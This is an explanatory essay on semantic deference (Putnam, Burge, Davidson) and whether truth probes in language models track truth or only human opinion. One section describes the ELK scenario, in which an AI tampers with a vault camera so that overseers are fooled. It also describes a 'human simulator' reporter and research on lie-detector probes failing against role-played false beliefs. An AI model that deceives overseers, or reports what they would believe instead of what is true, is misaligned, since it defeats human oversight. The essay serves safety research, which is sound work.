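# Semantic deference and the division of linguistic labour in text-trained models

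## Representing the world or representing what people say

Semantic deference means letting other speakers' usage settle what one's own word means or refers to. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when they use the word "elm", because other people know the difference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. Most users of a word rely on a few experts to tell what it applies to. Philosophers now ask whether a language model, a computer system trained on a vast body of human writing, can rely on human speakers in the same way. Researchers in AI safety ask a related question. They can find patterns inside such a system that separate true sentences from false ones, and they want to know whether these patterns track what is true or only what people would say is true.

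### How a text-trained model works

A text-trained model is a neural network, governed by adjustable numbers called weights, that learned by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the procedure in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", a trained network should give "be" the highest probability. When the probabilities fit the actual next token poorly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The text isn't labelled as true or false at this stage, and the network's score depends only on how well it predicts what somebody wrote.

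The network's internal states are the vectors (long lists of numbers) it computes between the input and the prediction. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector takes in information from the tokens before it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The earth is round". The vector at "The" contains nothing about the words that follow, but the vector at "round" has received information from the whole sentence, so researchers look there to find out what the network has computed about the sentence.

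Developers train the leading models of 2026 not only on text but also on images, the output of software tools, people's rankings of the models' answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. The text-only model is a simplification, but a useful one, because its only connection to elms is through people's sentences about elms. If a model were also trained on photographs of elms, it would be hard to tell whether its connection to the trees depended on the photographs or on what people say. There is some evidence that later training leaves the relevant structure in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the internal pattern separating true from false statements survived the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot.

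### Four terms and a test sentence

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things in the world it stands for. "Vienna" refers to a city.

The extension of a general word is the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "elm" contains every elm, including those nobody has ever seen.

The content of a thought, sentence or internal state is what it presents as being the case. Two states can differ in content even if they almost always occur together. For example, "it is raining" is about the weather, while "the forecasters say it is raining" is about forecasters.

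Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as their environment and how other people use the word. On this view, two people with the same vague beliefs about "elms" could refer to different trees if their communities used the word differently.

The sentence "arthritis can occur in the thigh" comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Doctors reject it because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints and the thigh is not a joint. Some lay speakers accept it because they suppose that arthritis is an ailment of the limbs in general. A large body of text can contain both usages. Suppose a researcher finds an internal state that takes a high value for true sentences and a low value for false ones. The sentence "Paris is in France" can't show whether the state follows truth or opinion, because it is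 true and everyone accepts it. A high value for the thigh sentence, which is false, would suggest that the state follows lay opinion.

A low value would be equally consistent with a state that follows truth and with one that follows doctors' verdicts, where a verdict is what competent speakers would say when asked whether a sentence is true. Telling the two apart requires a sentence that doctors are wrong about, but a researcher who relies on doctors for the labels will mislabel that sentence for as long as the doctors are mistaken.

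### The translator and the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave this worry its best-known form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, while the people watching still see a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor must register the tampering somewhere in its internal states, or it could not forecast the misleading picture so well.

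The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

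In the training cases the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same score. Their answers differ when somebody makes a fake good enough to fool the observer, which is when an honest answer matters most. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so scores higher than the translator. The argument shows that a bad outcome is compatible with perfect training scores, but it gives no estimate of how likely that outcome is. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear which reporter ordinary training would find.

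A text-trained model seems, if anything, to be in a worse position than the vault. It is trained entirely to predict what people write, so some representation of their opinions is useful in any case. It is less clear whether a separate representation of the truth would also be useful.

### What probes have found

The main tool for looking into the matter is the probe, a small classifier that reads a feature off a network's internal states. To build one, a researcher collects sentences with labels for true and false, runs each through the network, and records the vector $h$ at the end of the sentence in some chosen layer. The simplest probes compute

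$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

where $\theta$ is a direction in the space of vectors, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing $\theta$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. The probe receives only the numbers in $h$, never the sentence itself. When it also works on new sentences, researchers often call $\theta$ a truth direction.

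According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state must meet three conditions to represent something. It must carry information about that thing. The network must use the information, so that altering the state alters the output in an intelligible way. There must also be a standard by which the state can be wrong, which they trace to the function that training gave it. A probe tests only the first condition. An experimenter can test the second by changing the state and observing the output. Neither test does much to separate truth from accepted opinion, because the two coincide on most sentences, where a state tracking either one would carry the same information and push the output in the same direction.

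Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped to avoid human labels altogether. They noted that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce people's errors, and that a model trained for people's approval may produce errors that its judges cannot detect. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". After removing the average difference between the two groups, so that the probe cannot simply read off the last word, it looks for a probe that makes the following quantity small:

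$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had trained on most of the test material. Probes fitted with human labels reached 83.7%.

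Getting above chance without labels was a real achievement, but the formula does not refer to truth. For any feature $f$ that equals 1 or 0 for each question, setting $p(x^+) = f$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - f$ makes both terms exactly zero. "What a doctor would say" is such a feature, and so is "what a typical lay writer would say", as long as these people do not accept both a sentence and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features meet the consistency test, and reports experiments in which methods of this kind picked up another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

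Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more basic doubt about probes fitted with labels. They rebuilt an earlier set of such probes on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model, and got accuracies of about 0.81 to 0.83 on scientific facts that the probes had not been trained on. When they negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.41, which is below chance. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to between 0.53 and 0.60. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. The result is also evidence against the idea that the probes had found human opinion, since people who accept that the earth orbits the sun reject the negation.

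These findings are now dated, and newer models do better on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, but that more capable models tend to have a more consistent one, notably under negation.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis to explain why a text predictor would have such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking which kind of text is being processed helps prediction. In Llama3-8B, a linear probe separated true statements from altered ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. The hypothesis is plausible, but it would explain a feature for shared opinion about equally well. A writer who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh probably holds other folk-medical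 beliefs, and statements of those beliefs would also tend to appear together.

The most direct recent test uses role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to answer as characters with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They tried eight existing probes on 8,916 answers, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant. A score of 1 means a probe separates true answers from false ones perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. On one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, most of the older probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers followed the ordinary instruction and the false answers followed the character's. When both followed the character's instruction, several probes scored much lower. A probe from Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026), which asks the model whether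 its last answer was a lie, dropped from 0.90 to 0.33. Cooney had already concluded, from separate tests on models trained to hold hidden beliefs, that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a new probe on material that included cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 under the same hard conditions. So a probe can find a direction that follows neither the character's opinions nor whatever text is most likely to come next, which is a clear advance on 2023. It does not settle the older worry. The researchers kept only questions on which the ordinary assistant agreed with the established answer, such as whether the earth goes round the sun. On questions like that, a simulator of a well-informed person would score exactly as well as a translator.

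Other evidence suggests that truth directions follow what a model has read. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, an open model, using sentences about cities and Spanish-English translations. Copies of the model were then trained further on texts describing four different "worlds", and the original direction was applied, unchanged, to claims from each world. It still separated ordinary true and false sentences well in every copy, but it treated each copy's own world as the true one. Negating a claim lowered the reading if the claim came from that copy's world and raised it if the claim came from another, in all 12 cases that could be tested. The truth of a claim does not change from one copy to the next, so the direction cannot have been following truth there. But dependence on testimony does not show that a state is merely about testimony. A person brought up on false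 reports has beliefs that depend on what others told them, and those beliefs are still about the world, even though they are false.

### The deference proposal

Seen this way, the contrast between representing the world and representing what people say may be less sharp than the translator and the simulator make it look. When doctors use the word "arthritis", they are talking about a disease of the joints, not the word. A patient who defers to them is talking about the same disease, even if the patient has some wrong ideas about where it can occur. If speakers' words already refer to things in the world, then a model that simulates how competent speakers talk about arthritis may indirectly represent the disease. Whether an ailment of the thigh could count as "arthritis" may depend on little more than how competent speakers use the word. Whether a particular patient's knee is inflamed doesn't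 depend on usage, and doctors can get it wrong. One objection to the proposal is that a model of speech might represent only facts about what people call arthritis, and never the disease itself.

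## Putnam on words whose users cannot identify what they refer to

According to the deference proposal, a patient with only a rough idea of arthritis can still talk about the disease. Putnam gave the classic argument for such claims in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He attacked two ideas that most philosophers had taken for granted. The first was that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, one a person could be in even if nobody and nothing else existed. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the things it is true of. Together they imply that if two people are in exactly the same psychological state, their words must be true of the same things. Putnam looked for counterexamples, pairs of people in the same psychological state whose words are true of different things.

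Putnam once held a version of the older view himself. In *O desenvolvimento do externalismo semântico* (2016), the Portuguese translation of a lecture, he recalls that he and two colleagues supposed that every competent speaker has internalised rules that fix what a word means. He gave this up when he considered what the rules for "gold" might be. John Locke had included dissolving in aqua regia in the idea of gold, but Putnam did not know what aqua regia was. Every speaker may know that gold is a metal, but that doesn't distinguish it from tin.

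### Elm and beech

Putnam's idea of an elm was exactly the same as his idea of a beech, yet when he used the words, "elm" referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a speaker like Putnam who points at an elm and says "This is a beech". Listeners take the remark to be false. If the speaker's own idea fixed what "beech" refers to, the word would cover elms as well, and the remark would be true.

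Putnam rejects the suggestion that "elm" and "beech" are only vague when used by a speaker who cannot tell the trees apart. If they were, elms would be beeches, or at least borderline beeches, in that speaker's usage. They are neither, since the speaker is wrong to call an elm a beech.

The speaker may think of elms as "the trees that experts call elms" and of beeches as "the trees that experts call beeches". These are different thoughts, but they can pick out the right trees only with the help of the people around the speaker. Putnam argues against locating such differences in reference in the speaker's head by imagining Twin Earth, a distant planet just like ours except that people there have swapped the two names. The speaker has a double there who is the same molecule for molecule, but when the double says "elm", the word is true of beeches. The double also thinks of "the trees that experts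 call elms", but experts on Twin Earth use that name for beeches.

*The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* (2013) contrasts Putnam with the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held on to a "principle of discrimination", which says, roughly, that people can think about a thing only if they can tell it apart from other things. Putnam rejected the principle, and the elm speaker illustrates why. Anyone who keeps it has to explain what that speaker's false remark was about, or else count the ability to ask an expert as a way of telling the trees apart.

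### Gold and the division of labour

Putnam compares a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, some sell them, and others tell whether a ring is really gold. Anyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most of them don't need to be able to recognise the metal, because they can ask someone who can. The community has the tests for gold, although few of its members do. Putnam thought that philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, when words like "gold" are more like a steamship, which needs a crew.

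Putnam proposed that every linguistic community divides labour in this way, a hypothesis he had already put forward in *Meaning and reference* (Putnam, 1973). He meant that every community has at least some words whose criteria only some users know, and that the other users depend on organised cooperation with them. The claim is modest, since a few such words in each language would be enough. Putnam thinks that "chair" involves no such division, and that "water" involved none before the rise of chemistry. He cited no survey of languages, and left sociolinguists to investigate the hypothesis and work out how the cooperation operates in detail.

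### Twin Earth in 1750

Putnam thought that a word's extension depends partly on other speakers and partly on the environment. He did not accept the simpler rule that a word is true of whatever the experts would apply it to, though the examples so far might suggest it. The elm example mostly shows the role of other speakers. To show the role of the environment, he needed a case with no experts to rely on.

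In this version of Twin Earth, the trees have the same names as ours, but the lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". Putnam sets the story in about 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. A typical English speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue, but according to Putnam they use the word "water" to refer to different liquids.

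| | Earth, 1750 | Twin Earth, 1750 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid in the lakes | H2O | XYZ |
| What the best-informed people would call "water" | H2O and XYZ | H2O and XYZ |
| What "water" is true of | H2O | XYZ |

Suppose a traveller had brought a glass of XYZ to London in 1750. Everyone there, including the best chemist in the city, would have called it water. On Putnam's account they would all have been mistaken, because "water" was not true of XYZ even before chemistry improved. The extension of "water" on Earth therefore differed from the set of things that the experts of the day would have called "water".

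In 1750, experts on the two planets would have given the same verdict on any glass of either liquid, yet the extension of "water" differed between the planets. So no rule that takes only those verdicts as input could give the right extension on both. A perfect predictor of what people in 1750 would say about a glass of liquid would make the same predictions for both planets, so its predictions alone would not show which liquid "water" was true of on each.

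Putnam's explanation of the difference is that the two communities have different samples. A person who teaches the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water" takes it for granted that the glass holds the same liquid that people around there have mostly called "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the teacher takes the lesson back. In symbols,

$$x \text{ is water} \iff \text{same}_L(x, s)$$

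where $s$ stands for normal samples of the local stuff that people call "water", and $\text{same}_L$ is the relation of being the same liquid. Usage has its effect through $s$, because people would have had different samples if they had used the word for something else. The environment has its effect through $\text{same}_L$. Whether a new liquid matches the samples depends on what the two are made of, and it may take a great deal of research to find out.

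The samples in the formula are the actual ones, even when people talk about imaginary situations. If our lakes had been full of XYZ and everyone had called it "water", it would still not have been water. Putnam calls "water" rigid, a term he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. This means "water" is not short for "whatever people call water", since in the imagined situation people call XYZ "water".

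Someone who thinks experts settle what a word refers to might appeal to later experts. Putnam estimates that chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference, and he notes in passing that one could treat the case as a division of labour across time, with the speakers of 1750 relying on the chemists of 1800. He does not develop the idea, and it fits awkwardly with the rest of his view. He holds that future research could overturn even the most certain answer about what counts as the same liquid, and that there are surely truths nobody can ever verify. If that is right, the chemists of 1800 are better placed to find out what water is, but their agreement does not determine what it is.

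All of this depends on a judgement about an imaginary planet, and some people don't share that judgement. Tim Button says he doesn't in a review of Putnam's late collection *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* (2016), and there is evidence that people do not use "water" for H2O alone. If "water" had covered both liquids all along, the Londoners in the story would have been right. Button still accepts Putnam's general approach. He points out that Putnam thought of Twin Earth only in December 1972, after other considerations had led him to his view, such as the division of labour and the way scientists look for a hidden structure in their samples. Those considerations seem the better way to defend the general claim, although they leave open which words it applies to.

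### A word's meaning in four parts

If a word's extension can depend on things its users don't know, what do they have to know? Putnam proposed that a description of a word's meaning should have at least four parts, which he filled in for "water" roughly as follows.

| Part | Entry for "water" |
|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, etc. |
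| Extension | H2O, give or take impurities |

Syntactic markers give a word's grammatical category. Semantic markers give the broad category of thing the word applies to, and people very rarely have to revise them. People can easily imagine a tiger without stripes but struggle to imagine that tigers are not animals. Putnam (1970) explained in *Is Semantics Possible?* that a natural kind is a class of things whose usual features are "held together" or explained by deep-lying mechanisms.

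The first three parts describe what an individual speaker knows or can do, while the extension is what the word is true of, whether or not anyone knows what that is. The entry for a speaker in 1750 therefore also has H2O in the last row, although nobody had heard of H2O then. The entry for Twin Earth differs only in that row.

The stereotype is a conventional idea of what a typical member of the kind is like, and the community requires anyone who uses the word to know at least that much. In Putnam's test for it, an adult with otherwise excellent English who has never learned the word "tiger" asks people what it means. If stripes belong to the stereotype, people should typically mention them. The requirement varies from word to word. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but for "elm" they only need to know that elms are common deciduous trees. Putnam imagines a people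 who expect everyone to tell elms from beeches, and who would say that he did not know what their words for those trees meant.

A speaker can fall below this minimum and still use a word with its normal extension. Putnam imagines someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. This person has not properly acquired the word, but the question is still about tigers. To acquire a word in Putnam's sense, a speaker must use it well enough that others accept the usage, and must be situated in the world and in a community in a way that gives the word its usual extension. He says much less about what the second condition requires.

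A stereotype doesn't have to be accurate. Three hundred years ago, people in New England shared the idea that witches made pacts with Satan. That helped them talk to one another about witches, but it did not help where they needed the idea to be true. However, Putnam thought most stereotypes have to be fairly accurate, or people could hardly communicate at all.

### Opinions, tests and samples

Putnam says that ordinary users rely on experts, but he doesn't settle what they rely on them for. There are at least three possibilities. "Gold" might be true of whatever the experts would say is gold, whatever would pass their tests if the tests were done properly, or whatever is the same metal as the samples that the tests are meant to identify. He writes that people defer to the judgement of experts in cases of doubt, which suggests that they rely on the experts' opinions. He also writes that the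 community possesses the experts' ways of recognising a substance, which suggests that they rely on the tests. His account of extension relies on samples. Mandelkern and Linzen take him to mean that people use "beech" for whatever tree experts take it to refer to, but this could mean either the kind of tree the experts have in mind or the particular trees they would pick out.

Suppose a jeweller glances at a plated ring and declares it gold, but a proper test would show that it isn't. A customer who repeats what the jeweller said has presumably said something false, so deferring to an expert about the word "gold" does not mean that the expert is right about every ring.

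Separating tests from samples requires a more unusual case. Putnam imagines a piece of metal, X, that a modern laboratory could easily distinguish from gold but nobody in Archimedes' time could have. Archimedes would have called X gold, and X would have passed every test he had. Putnam holds that X was never in the extension of the Greek word for gold, because it does not share the hidden structure of normal gold.

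An obvious objection is that we are judging Archimedes by our theory. Putnam replies that Archimedes could have checked much of the evidence himself. For example, X might have separated into two metals when melted, while the rest of his gold did not. Archimedes would then have had his own reason to suspect that X was different. Putnam thought Archimedes would have agreed that X wasn't gold if someone had also told him about its structure. This is a guess about what an ancient Greek would have said, and Putnam admits that nobody can be certain that Greek words for natural kinds worked like English ones.

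Putnam had a broader reason for preferring samples to tests. In *Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'"* (2010), Floyd says he was partly answering the then popular idea that words change their meanings and referents when people's beliefs change. On that view, "gold" would refer to something new whenever the tests improved. Putnam makes the same point in his lecture using kinetic energy. Physicists in 1899 defined it as half the mass times the square of the velocity, and Einstein's theory added a correction in 1905. Putnam says physicists were talking about the same quantity in both years and had come to understand it better. If the formula had fixed the reference, the later physicists would have changed the subject instead of correcting an error. In *Some Remarks on Putnam's Contributions to Semantics* (2013), Burge credits Putnam with distinguishing sharply between identifying a natural kind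 and determining its more fundamental nature.

The appeal to samples still leaves people some choices. Two liquids count as the same if they share their important physical properties, and Putnam says that importance depends on people's interests. In one setting "water" means the chemically pure liquid, and in another it means what is in Lake Michigan. Samples can also turn out to be of more than one kind. People use "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which are chemically quite different. Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water.

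In other cases there is no hidden structure, and surface features determine what the word applies to. Putnam uses diseases to illustrate the difference. Typical cases of tuberculosis have a common cause, so doctors can be wrong about whether a patient has it even when the symptoms seem to fit. Typical cases of some other diseases share only a cluster of symptoms, so the experts' criteria do much more to determine what counts as the disease.

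## Burge on thoughts held with incomplete understanding

Putnam described the speaker of 1750 and his double on Twin Earth as in the same psychological state, even though their words were true of different liquids. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that the difference can extend to what people think. His argument needs only a patient who slightly misunderstands an ordinary word. He was arguing against individualism, the view that what a person thinks depends only on facts about that person, considered apart from their surroundings and other people. Burge calls the opposite view anti-individualism. Philosophers usually call it social externalism when the outside facts are about other people.

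### The patient and his doctor

The argument has three steps. In the first, a man who speaks good English has had arthritis for years. He believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, that there are several kinds of arthritis, and that having arthritis is better than having liver cancer. He tells his doctor he is afraid that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which the man could have found in any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

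In the second step, the same man grows up in a community where doctors, dictionary writers and informed lay people use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints. The man himself is the same in both communities from birth until he tells the doctor about his fear. He has the same diseases and pains, he hears and says the same words at the same times, and the same sentences run through his head. In both communities he picked up the word from casual conversation or reading, and nothing he heard counted for or against using it for an ailment of the thigh.

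In the third step, Burge judges what the man believes in the imagined community. The man's word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, and he has no other word that does. Burge finds it hard to see how the man could have acquired the notion of arthritis. He concludes that the man probably has no beliefs about arthritis, not even that he has had it for years or that his father had it. When the man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about a wider class of ailments, which philosophers often call "tharthritis".

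So the man has a false belief in one community and a true one in the other, though his body, sensations and inner speech are the same in both. If those facts fixed what he thinks, he would have the same belief both times. Burge adds that the man could have died as soon as he spoke, so the difference cannot come from what the doctor then tells him.

Burge remarks that the argument also works in reverse, according to MIT's study questions, *Burge, ‘Individualism and the mental’*. Suppose a patient rightly believes that arthritis occurs only in joints. In the community with the wider usage, he would slightly misunderstand the word. The conclusion therefore also covers people who have made no mistake, since their thoughts about arthritis depend on how others use the word too.

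Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) uses sunburn to explain how a thought could differ when nothing inside the person does. Two patches of skin can be in exactly the same condition although only one is sunburned, because only one was damaged by the sun. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Davidson thought that what people think depends in a similar way on their history with things outside them, but he did not accept Burge's account of the role other speakers play.

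### What the argument adds to Putnam

The lakes on Twin Earth contain a different liquid from those on Earth, whereas in Burge's story both communities have the same ailments and only classify them differently. Other speakers' usage must therefore explain the whole difference in what the patient thinks.

Burge's argument also applies to words that don't name natural kinds. "Arthritis" covers any inflammation of the joints, including gout, so it doesn't pick out a single hidden structure the way "water" picks out H2O. The argument requires only a person who has beliefs involving a notion they don't fully understand. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, gives the example of someone who calls both sofas and overstuffed armchairs "sofas". It is natural to say that she has beliefs about sofas but is wrong about which things are sofas.

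Burge later gave separate arguments about the physical environment, including one about water. Seymour (1992), in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, regards the 1979 argument as more fundamental than the physical ones and less demanding in its metaphysical assumptions. It requires a judgement about what the patient believes, but not a view about the essence of water.

### The metalinguistic reading

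Sawyer stresses that the thought experiment is not a deductive proof, because an individualist can describe the patient differently. On the metalinguistic reading, the patient has his own concept, which covers ailments of the limbs as well as the joints. He is right that he has one of these ailments in his thigh, and his only mistake is thinking that English speakers call it "arthritis". Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, defends a view of this kind. The view is attractive because the man is disposed to think and act in the same way in both communities. It would be simpler to credit him with the same concept in both and say that in one of them he uses the wrong word for it.

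| | Burge's reading | Metalinguistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about his thigh, in our community | It has arthritis (false) | It has tharthritis (true) |
| Belief about his thigh, in the imagined community | It has tharthritis (true) | It has tharthritis (true) |
| His mistake in our community | About the disease, and usually also about the word | About the word only |

Burge's description of the conversation contains one reply. The patient gives up his belief and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh, rather than telling the doctor that he was right and only needs a better word. This supports Burge's reading but isn't conclusive, because the doctor's answer may also have persuaded the patient that his thigh and his wrists have different kinds of ailment. In that case he would have changed his mind about his thigh even if "arthritis" had been his private word for both.

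Burge also appeals to what he calls "a certain responsibility to communal practice". People hold one another to the usual meanings of words, and they hold themselves to them too. Someone who finds out that a word means something else rarely insists that they were speaking a language of their own. (How ready a speaker must be to accept correction is a further question.)

Moreover, someone who is mistaken about a word can also be mistaken about the thing it refers to. Because the patient misunderstands "arthritis", he may well come to believe something false about arthritis. To refute Burge, a defender of the metalinguistic reading must show that the patient has no false belief about the disease at all, and showing that he misunderstands the word is not enough.

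Reinterpreting ordinary reports of belief in this way also makes it harder to generalise about people. Most people understand most words a little differently from their neighbours. If every such difference produced a different concept, people who fear they have arthritis would not all fear the same thing, and we could no longer straightforwardly say that they tend to see a doctor. Sawyer thinks every such reinterpretation loses useful generalisations about how people think and behave.

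On a cruder version of the reading, all of the patient's beliefs about arthritis are beliefs about an English word. This seems wrong, because a French patient who has never heard the English word can also believe that arthritis is better than liver cancer.

Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, thinks that what the patient means depends on whom he is talking to. When he speaks to his doctor, he means roughly that the disease doctors call "arthritis" is in his thigh. When he complains to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only that it worsens the pain in his knuckles and thigh. Jackman accepts that most speakers could not articulate their intention to follow the doctor's usage, but he thinks the intention can still show in how they respond when their beliefs conflict.

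Jackman's paraphrase of the remark to the doctor mentions a word, so the patient's belief is partly about other people's usage and, through that usage, about a disease. The disease that doctors call "arthritis" is arthritis, so what the patient tells the doctor is still false. However, not everyone can rely on other people's usage to refer to the disease. Jackman quotes Davidson's point that if everyone meant by "elm" only what others mean by it, the word would have no reference. Somebody's use of it has to connect with the trees more directly.

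The dispute about the patient has the same form as the question whether a text-trained model represents arthritis or only talk of arthritis. An internal state with a high value for the thigh sentence could represent something false about the disease or something true about how some people use the word. Unlike such a model, though, the patient has pains in his wrists and thigh, so a defender of the metalinguistic reading can say that his private notion is of the ailment behind those pains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge came to see thoughts about arthritis, water and sofas as depending, in complex ways, on more basic categories from perception. His argument about the patient therefore can't simply be applied to a system that has never perceived anything.

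### What reports of belief can show

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers in the early twenty-first century denied anti-individualism, the general view that most thoughts depend on something outside the thinker. A philosopher can accept this view and still reject the arthritis argument, as Davidson did.

Like the patient, Davidson had once misunderstood arthritis. He believed that it was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and did not know that gout counted. Suppose he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, both say "Carl has arthritis". On Burge's view, they express the same belief. Davidson imagines someone reporting this by telephone to a doctor who is trying to make a diagnosis. The report "Arthur and Davidson both believe Carl has arthritis" could mislead the doctor, so a careful reporter would add that Davidson thinks arthritis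 must come from calcium deposits. In Davidson's opinion, the need for this addition shows that the simple report was not quite right, though people often take others at their word because it saves trouble.

Burge can reply that the report was true but incomplete, and Davidson admits that his example doesn't rule this out. Davidson's underlying reason for disagreeing is that the content of one belief depends on the content of others, so there can be no simple rule for attributing a single belief to someone from their words. He also rejects the appeal to responsibility. A community may reasonably treat speakers as committed to what their words usually mean, but he thinks this has nothing directly to do with what they meant or believed. Similarly, signing a form can commit someone to terms they never read, but it doesn't show that they had those terms in mind.

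Davidson's other objection concerns self-knowledge. People ordinarily know what they think without gathering evidence. If the community's usage fixed the contents of their thoughts, he argues, anyone who half-understood a word would often be wrong about their own beliefs. This objection looks weaker than the one about reports. *24.500 Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), an MIT course handout, questions whether there is a conflict, since Davidson himself had argued that Putnam's cases do not threaten self-knowledge. Someone on Twin Earth who says what she believes about "water" uses the same word to report the belief as to express it, so her report is correct even if she knows no chemistry. The patient can do the same when he says "I believe I have arthritis in my thigh".

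Brian Loar held that Burge's case shows how people ordinarily report beliefs, but not how a scientific psychology should classify the thoughts that explain behaviour. Seymour agrees. A rough draft by Segal (2006), *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, gives a version of Loar's main example. The patient goes to France and becomes competent with the French word "arthrite", but doesn't realise that it translates "arthritis". He accepts in English that he has arthritis in his thigh, but rejects the French translation. If both words expressed the same thought in his case, he would be contradicting himself. Since he is rational, he must have two ways of thinking of the disease, even though the two words have the same public meaning.

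Segal separates two claims that this example might undermine. The first is that a public word expresses the same content for everyone who uses it, and the French example counts strongly against that. The second is that expert opinion helps determine what a speaker's concept is true of. Segal rejects this too, because the patient already means arthritis by "arthrite" and so presumably means something else by "arthritis", but he admits that this argument is less conclusive. Another of his examples suggests why. A man has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman but doesn't know they were the same person, so he has two ways of thinking of one man. The patient could likewise have two ways of thinking of arthritis. Loar's example is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that deference gives people the same thoughts as experts than against the idea that it gives them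 thoughts about the same disease.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to the idea of a public language that the patient could misuse, because people belong to many overlapping groups and languages have no sharp boundaries. He held that scientists should study the linguistic knowledge in an individual's head, and that "English" in the everyday sense is too ill-defined to help explain anyone's thoughts. Burge could answer that the patient relies on his doctor's usage, which is a real relation between people whether or not English has clear limits. That is a fair answer in the patient's case, but the objection is harder to meet when a speaker belongs to two groups that use a word differently, since Burge would then need a reason to count one group's usage rather than the other's.

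### The man who doubted that sofas were for sitting on

In the arthritis case, the doctor is right and the patient doesn't know the definition. In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge describes a man, A, who knows the definition but thinks it is false. Sawyer and Segal both discuss this case in detail.

A has learned the word "sofa" in the normal way and can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone. He knows that people say they are furniture for sitting on. He begins to suspect that this is a delusion, or a cover for some other practice, and that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts. He admits that people have sat on some of them, but he thinks most would collapse under any considerable weight. He proposes reasonable tests to find out.

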